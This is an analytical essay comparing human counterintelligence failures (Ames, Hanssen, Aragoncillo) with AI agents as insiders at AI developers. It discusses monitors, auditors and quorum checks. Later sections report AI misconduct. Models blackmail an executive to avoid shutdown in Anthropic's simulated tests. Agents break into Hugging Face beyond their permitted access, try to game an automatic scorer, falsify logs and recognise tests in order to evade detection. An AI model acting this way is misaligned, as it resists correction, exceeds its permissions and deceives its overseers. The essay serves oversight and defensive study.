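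In reviewing the Ames and Hanssen cases, the Inspector General met supervisors who had been unwilling to influence certain investigations because they thought they might be suspects themselves. Until 2003 the FBI had no written rule about who should step aside in such cases and who should take over. Without one, a careful manager might step aside, but a spy in the same position would have good reason to stay.

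### A small team with few outsiders

The CIA, by contrast, accepted that it might have a mole but involved very few people in the search. The task force it set up in October 1986 had four members, two of them brought back from retirement. Successive heads of operations thought that a small team was less likely to alert a mole. The CIA did not require any of the four to have training in investigation or finance, and the team drew up no formal list of suspects.

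By 1988 only one investigator was searching for whoever had caused the losses. That spring the CIA also opened an inquiry into an officer from the Soviet division who was spending far more than the job paid. The inquiry took up much of the investigator's time for about a year, and the money turned out to be from a spouse's inheritance. He was also reviewing the 90 employees of another CIA office that the KGB might have penetrated during that time. In October 1988 he reported ten suspects there, but said that there were "so many problem personalities" that none stood out. When a colleague reported Ames's spending in November 1989, the same investigator took on that inquiry too.

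The team could have turned to the CIA's own financial managers and auditors, or to the FBI, but it was reluctant to involve any of them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the team felt that outsiders would not understand the culture of the operations directorate. It also wanted to keep its inquiry secret. It waited for Ames's routine polygraph in 1991 because an early test might have warned him, and it did not brief the examiners to ask about specific purchases or go back to the colleagues who had voiced doubts about him.

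These precautions made some sense, because a suspect who learns of an inquiry can destroy evidence, flee or stop spying. Hanssen followed the FBI's inquiry into his own approach to a GRU officer. But keeping a team small protects a secret less than it seems to. If one employee in 1,000 is disloyal, a team of four has a 0.4% chance of including a mole and a team of 20 has a 2% chance. Even if the rate were one in 100, the chances would be about 4% and 18%. The CIA's team of four had that lower risk, but it spent years without the skills to interpret bank statements properly.

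A better way to keep an inquiry safe is to choose members who could not have known the secret when it was lost. The list of people with access can be used to find them, since someone who joined after the loss, or who worked somewhere that never held the secret, cannot have caused it. The CIA could have picked auditors from outside operations on that basis. One of them might still have been a second mole, but none could have been the mole the team was looking for, which could not be guaranteed with a team of experienced operations officers.

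The joint CIA-FBI unit of 1991 showed the benefit of combining investigators who know the suspects with investigators who don't. Its two CIA members often knew the suspects personally and concentrated on officers who had problems or, in the words of one account, "some kind of vibes about them". The two FBI members mostly did not know the suspects and worked from records of who had had access. Ames was on everyone's list. The unit did more to identify individual suspects in a few months than the CIA had done in five years, though Ames's finances were not examined thoroughly until 1992.

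Using outsiders does not guarantee a sound investigation. In the late 1990s, FBI agents, who were outsiders to the CIA, pursued an innocent CIA officer for years. An outsider helps by not sharing the loyalties and suspicions that could mislead the other investigators, but needs enough authority to challenge their conclusions. The CIA officers involved in that investigation had too little authority to challenge the FBI's theory.

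### The Inspector General's remedies

In 2003 the Inspector General made 21 recommendations to the FBI, several of which dealt with the problem of an agency checking itself. The most important was a permanent unit whose only job was to investigate whether someone had penetrated the bureau. Temporary teams had looked at each loss separately, written a report and disbanded. A permanent unit could compare losses over several years and notice when an operation had gone quiet for no obvious reason.

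The Inspector General also wanted a senior officer from the CIA or another agency to work in the FBI section that ran espionage investigations. It wanted someone other than the case agents to review who had opened the case files. In 2003 the FBI relied on the case agents for this, but they received no warning when someone without permission tried to read their files. The Inspector General also wanted a separate search for employees who used the system to find out whether they were under investigation, as Hanssen had done.

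Four years later the Inspector General checked what the FBI had done about it.

| Recommendation in 2003 | Position in September 2007 |
|---|---|
| A unit that only looks for spies in the FBI | Set up in 2002 with two other programmes to run; after years of disagreement, the FBI agreed to remove them |
| A senior post for an outside officer in the espionage section | FBI had asked the CIA for someone, and the CIA had agreed verbally; nobody had started |
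| Independent, real-time monitoring of computer searches | Considerable progress, most of it classified; the old case system still had weaknesses |
| One place to collect damaging information about staff | Not done; several offices shared it partly at their discretion |
| A written rule on stepping aside | In force since October 2003 |
| Damage assessments led from outside the FBI | Done for Hanssen; under way for Aragoncillo |

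The FBI resisted or delayed longest the two remedies that gave someone the authority to suspect the FBI itself. It reasoned that the CIA officers it had placed in its operational sections would notice problems earlier there. The Inspector General accepted this benefit but pointed out that these officers would no longer be involved once a problem became an investigation, the stage at which the FBI had gone wrong before. In its published account of the review, the Inspector General said that an outsider could help ensure an objective evaluation of the evidence. The FBI promised to carry out the remaining measures but gave no date, according to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*.

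The Aragoncillo case tested the new arrangements while the FBI was still building them. On 5 November 2004 an analyst walking past Aragoncillo's desk saw that he had searched the case system for "Philippines" and "corruption", though his group worked on terrorism. She reported it the same day, and the security officer wrote in a memo that people were more careful since the Hanssen case. In his reply, which the review quotes, the officer doubted that there was a problem, because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and he would hardly do something improper where everyone could see it. The officer said he would keep an eye on the situation, but he never considered auditing the searches.

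In March 2005 the same officer helped write a report to headquarters about Aragoncillo's part in a friend's immigration case, but did not connect the two matters. The Security Division treated the report as ordinary misconduct and passed it to another division. In early July the head of the office, who had just learned of the analyst's warning, had one month of Aragoncillo's searches checked and found that he had regularly searched for his own name. A wider check found that he had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his work. The FBI opened an espionage investigation within a week and arrested him in September.

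The security officer was loyal and had done all the required training. But if he had been protecting Aragoncillo, the eight months after the analyst's warning might have looked the same. Her report went only to him, he could decide that it did not matter, and no rule required a copy to go to the headquarters unit that looked for spies. The FBI's new system worked quickly once it had the evidence, but whether it got the evidence depended on his judgement.

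### Reporting lines and whistleblowers

A developer's staff would normally report a suspicion about a colleague to the security team, directly or through a manager. If the suspicion concerns the head of security, an investigator or the engineer who runs the logs, it needs another route, such as the general counsel or a committee of the board, like the one that oversees safety and security at OpenAI. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a similar alternative route. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the official in charge of it, and reports about that official's own conduct could go to the board.

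Board members can order an investigation but cannot carry it out themselves, so they will depend on the staff who know the systems unless they can hire someone else. Companies commonly have a law firm engage outside forensic experts, who report to the lawyers and the board. This makes the investigation fairly independent. To be useful, the experts also need copies of the logs from a source the suspect does not control, before the suspect hears about the inquiry.

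California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers with the power to deal with them. It covers staff whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so it applies mainly to the security function. Large developers must also have an anonymous channel for these reports and keep their directors informed of them. The company does not have to send a report to any director or officer accused in it, whereas the FBI had no such written rule when Hanssen worked there.

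The law is less suited to treachery by insiders. It protects employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, and a colleague's odd logins would often be neither. However, the act requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", so ignoring an obvious internal theft might count as a breach. An infrastructure engineer with no safety duties might be the first to notice something, but may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. A report would also give the authorities a lead but no access to the company's logs.

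### Help from government counterintelligence

Unlike a developer, the FBI can tap a suspect's telephone with a court's permission, obtain bank records, follow people, and ask its sources in a foreign intelligence service whether they have heard of a spy at an AI company. Such sources matter most for catching a careful mole. Information from foreign intelligence officials led to both Howard and Montes, and the FBI identified Hanssen only after it received information from outside. According to RAND's 2024 report, reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

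Such help does cover insiders, and it works best when the company already has a suspicion. Google's investigators found Ding's uploads before the FBI took over the case. Without a lead from the company or a foreign source, the FBI has no general right to read a developer's staff logs. It also cannot readily share classified intelligence with a security manager who has no clearance. A developer might therefore have to follow the FBI's advice to restrict an employee's access, or to leave it unchanged, without knowing the evidence.

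The arrangement also has the Hanssen problem. Most companies deal with the authorities through their security teams, but if someone at the developer tells the FBI that the company's own investigator seems dishonest, the FBI needs a contact there who is not that investigator. A developer should give the FBI a second contact in advance, probably in the legal department.

### Evaluators and auditors from outside

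On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported that month. An evaluator who works in the building can see more than one who receives a finished model for a week. The evaluator can ask how staff ran a test, talk to the people involved and perhaps repeat it, which makes it harder for a single employee to hide a model's dangerous ability.

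The pledge came in an essay about slowing the development of AI, so it most naturally applies to evaluating what the models can do. Evaluators doing that work could catch a falsified test result, but they would have no particular reason to see badge records or the list of people who can approve access to the weights, and they might lack the skills to interpret such records. They would also be insiders with close knowledge of the tests, so somebody would have to vet them.

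The White House accord of 29 September comes closer to what the Inspector General wanted for the FBI. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The internal controls could well include rules on who may copy the weights and who reviews the logs. But the accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Illinois also has an audit law for AI developers. Under either, protection against insiders depends on whether the auditor examines how the company checks its security staff or only whether it has a written policy.

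Financial auditors offer a useful model and a warning. They test samples of transactions themselves and usually report to a committee of the board. But the company chooses and pays them, and they are not meant to catch every fraud.

The closest thing so far to an independent investigation of a frontier developer followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which reported how many agents were involved, how many messages they had exchanged, and what METR judged had motivated them. To do that, METR must have seen detailed records of what the agents did and wrote, far more than outsiders normally see.

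An investigation of staff would be much harder to open to outsiders than an investigation of AI agents. Agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do on a developer's systems, and they have no private telephones, bank accounts or employment rights. An employee who passes on a suspect's name over dinner leaves no record at the company. Outside investigators who work from the developer's records also depend on whoever collects them, and in an insider case that could be the suspect or one of the suspect's colleagues.

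Even limited outside access would be valuable. The FBI needed only one month of Aragoncillo's searches to see that something was wrong. An external auditor could pick a random month, get the logs of a developer's security administrators and investigators from a copy those staff cannot edit, and look for people who had searched for their own names, opened cases they were not working on or approved their own requests. The auditor would not need to read the model weights or know the company's research. Unlike Hanssen, the administrators would have to consider that a stranger might read their logs.

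## Does the lesson reach AI agents that do security and evaluation work?

AI models now do some of the work of the engineers and evaluators an outside auditor would check. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or searching files, often for hours without a person directing each step. An agent that reviews alerts or grades tests has some of the power of a person in the same job.

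Comparing AI agents to human insiders works fairly well for access and for influence over what a company believes, but poorly for motive. The comparison is most useful as a warning about replacing two people who check each other with two copies of one model.

### Work that models already do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. That figure covers all code, so it does not show how much of Claude's work concerns permissions, logs or storage for the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck. Claude also helps with those reviews, so the same model may write a change and help check it.

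OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes models in several other roles. Some score the work of other models during training. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a second model can review actions that need special permission and block them or ask the user. OpenAI has also used its models to look for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure, and is building tools to do this testing regularly.

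OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning text that models write as they work, to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. The monitors alert staff, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. People still decide whether to pause, but only for activity the monitors flag. A monitor that missed something would have the same effect as the security officer who saw no problem in Aragoncillo's searches.

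Anthropic even relies on its models to measure how much of its work they do. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and acknowledged that its models had made the ratings. Surveys may be no more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

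### Insiders without a motive

Graves argues that an AI system with access, tasks and discretion is in an "insider-like position" even though it is not a spy. Her threshold is fairly narrow: the system must have trusted access, some freedom to decide, and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, and its workings must be hard to inspect. This excludes wrong answers, which are an accuracy problem, and software flaws that let in attackers, which are a cybersecurity problem.

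She concludes from Hanssen and Ames that someone who understands the checks can influence what they find. Philby is her closest parallel for a model that selects and summarises evidence. She also uses the 1973 Yom Kippur War, a case with no traitor. Israel had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but its analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had air superiority. A model that ranks reports could apply a similar assumption before any analyst sees them.

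Graves proposes that intelligence agencies appoint AI counterintelligence officers, who would work for the agency, not the company supplying the model. They would check which data each agent used, which reports it influenced, and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. They would also reinvestigate models periodically, as agencies do with staff. If a model proved unreliable, the agency would have to work out which past judgments to reopen.

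Her article is about intelligence agencies. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency would have AI "co-workers" helping to draft key judgments within a couple of years. An AI developer could also adopt much of her proposal by recording which evaluations each model graded and which release decisions relied on them. It could then reopen those decisions by rerunning the tests.

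Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Their June 2026 memorandum comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the AI Policy Network. They base the argument on American definitions of insider risk, which require only authorised access and a harmful act, intentional or not. However, most government programmes against insiders define an insider as a person, so they may not cover models.

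They recommend that the US government test models under adversarial conditions that resemble their actual use, monitor them continuously, and add controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the testing and monitoring. They also recommend that the government define in advance what behaviour would make a model lose its access.

The argument is a convincing reason to extend the programmes, but "functionally indistinguishable" overstates the similarity. A definition that covers carelessness as well as treachery covers nearly everyone with access, so two insiders can both fit it without being much alike. Pistillo and colleagues also say that the government has dealt successfully with human insiders, but two of their examples, Hanssen and Montes, spied for many years. Programmes copied from the old ones for AI would have the same weaknesses.

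### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude could read in the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tried similar set-ups on 16 models from several developers, and most of them used blackmail at least some of the time. In other set-ups, models leaked confidential information.

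*Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's own report on the tests, found that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs of one scenario, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. The rates therefore show what models can do in an extreme situation, and are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would resort to blackmail.

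A further experiment suggests that such tests could also understate the danger, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

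By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Graves. The company blamed the earlier behaviour on training text full of stories about AI systems that resist being switched off. It found that training on the reasons for good behaviour worked much better than training on examples of it, which made little difference.

This is real progress on a known fault, but the company that makes the model reported it, and the scenario had been public for almost a year. Graves thinks the low rate is the wrong thing to focus on, because a model in an intelligence agency is unlikely to blackmail anyone and could do more harm by distorting analysis.

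A low rate of serious misbehavior is also less reassuring for AI agents than for staff, because a developer can run so many copies. If an agent misbehaved seriously in one run in 10,000, a batch of 30,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such run.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were the subjects of an OpenAI test, which used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure whether the company's models could exploit particular software flaws. OpenAI ran the models in an environment meant to be isolated, and it left out the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could see their full ability. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest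 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to be working separately, but had found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the customer content they reached consisted of five datasets,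 all apparently connected with the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service to communicate. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. It closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

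OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

The agents were partly insiders and partly outside attackers. In May, agents in training built an earlier message board using credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software, much as Hanssen used a computer system he was allowed to use. By July they were exploiting flaws to get access nobody had granted them. None of them had a job in OpenAI's security function, so the incident does not show how a model would behave if the company trusted it with one.

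### What the agents were trying to do

Investigators inferred the agents' aims from their messages and chains of thought. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept solutions to impossible tasks. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, while 21 wanted to help other agents. A model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

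Neither report found a plan to harm Hugging Face. One of its employees, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In their chains of thought, the agents often recognised that the attack was outside the task, but this seldom stopped them. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious.

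No agent reported the attack to a person, and a search of about 1,300 records found only three to six in which an agent had considered reporting anything of the kind. Aragoncillo's colleague, by contrast, reported him the same day. A developer can't assume that at least one of many agents will report an attack.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined, and all of these entries appeared to be small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they are about different logs. According to both reports, the agents were mainly trying to deceive automatic graders, and there was little sign that they tried to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring for a company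 that uses models as graders.

OpenAI stresses that the conditions were unusual. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses for its public products reduced the tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. Its reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the tested runs. An ordinary customer is therefore much less likely to see such behaviour. But these figures don't apply to evaluations like this one, which OpenAI ran with safeguards off.

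### No paymaster, and no private life

A model has no debts or foreign handler, and it can't take bribes like the payments that gave Ames away. Someone could still tamper with its training data or instructions, which is one reason Graves wants repeated checks, but the bad behavior at OpenAI didn't require tampering. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and the training system rewarded the result. A developer investigating an agent's bad behavior would do better to examine its training than to look for a recruiter.

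A developer can also deal with a suspect model far more easily than with a suspect employee. OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving this family of models by 23 July and stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. It needed no warrant or disciplinary hearing, and it could search the chains of thought from millions of earlier runs. If the FBI had held such records of Hanssen's thinking, it might have stopped him after his first package to the GRU in 1979.

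Those records help only if somebody reads them. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs, where the trouble developed. After locking the internal model away, OpenAI told the outside investigators that neither they nor its own researchers could question it.

Chains of thought can also be misleading. Anthropic has developed a technique that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. According to Graves, it suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview recognized they were being tested more often than they said in their written answers. In one training task, Mythos Preview cheated while its internal activity showed it considering how to avoid detection. Nobody had even a partial translation of this kind for Ames, who passed his polygraph tests.

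### Copies as colleagues

Being able to copy a model makes it easier to study, but a copy is a worse second reviewer than another person would be. Quorum approval works because two employees are unlikely to be disloyal at the same time. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful requests. Two reviewers who made mistakes independently would both approve one in a million. Two copies of one model, given the same instructions and the same request, would tend to make the same mistakes. If the second copy approved half of the harmful requests the first had approved, one in 2,000 would get through.

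The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a version of this problem. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol was one of the two models involved. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. They did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have. They judged that a careful person with enough time would have made far fewer mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time they had.

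*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of collusion between models if companies use AI to assess the risks of their internal models. The check can also fail without collusion, because a model grading a copy of itself could approve a badly designed test if both have the same gap in their knowledge.

Using another developer's model to check the work should help, though perhaps not by much, because the models that chose blackmail in Anthropic's tests came from several companies. If Anthropic is right that stories about rebellious machines caused the behaviour, models from any developer that trains on the same stories could have the same fault. A person who reads a random sample of the work would be more independent, but reviewers' time is already scarce at Anthropic.

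A developer can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, which it could hardly do with two employees. It could give both models several thousand requests it knows are harmful, then count how many each approves and how many both approve. If the models could tell that the requests were tests, though, they might perform better than they do in everyday work.
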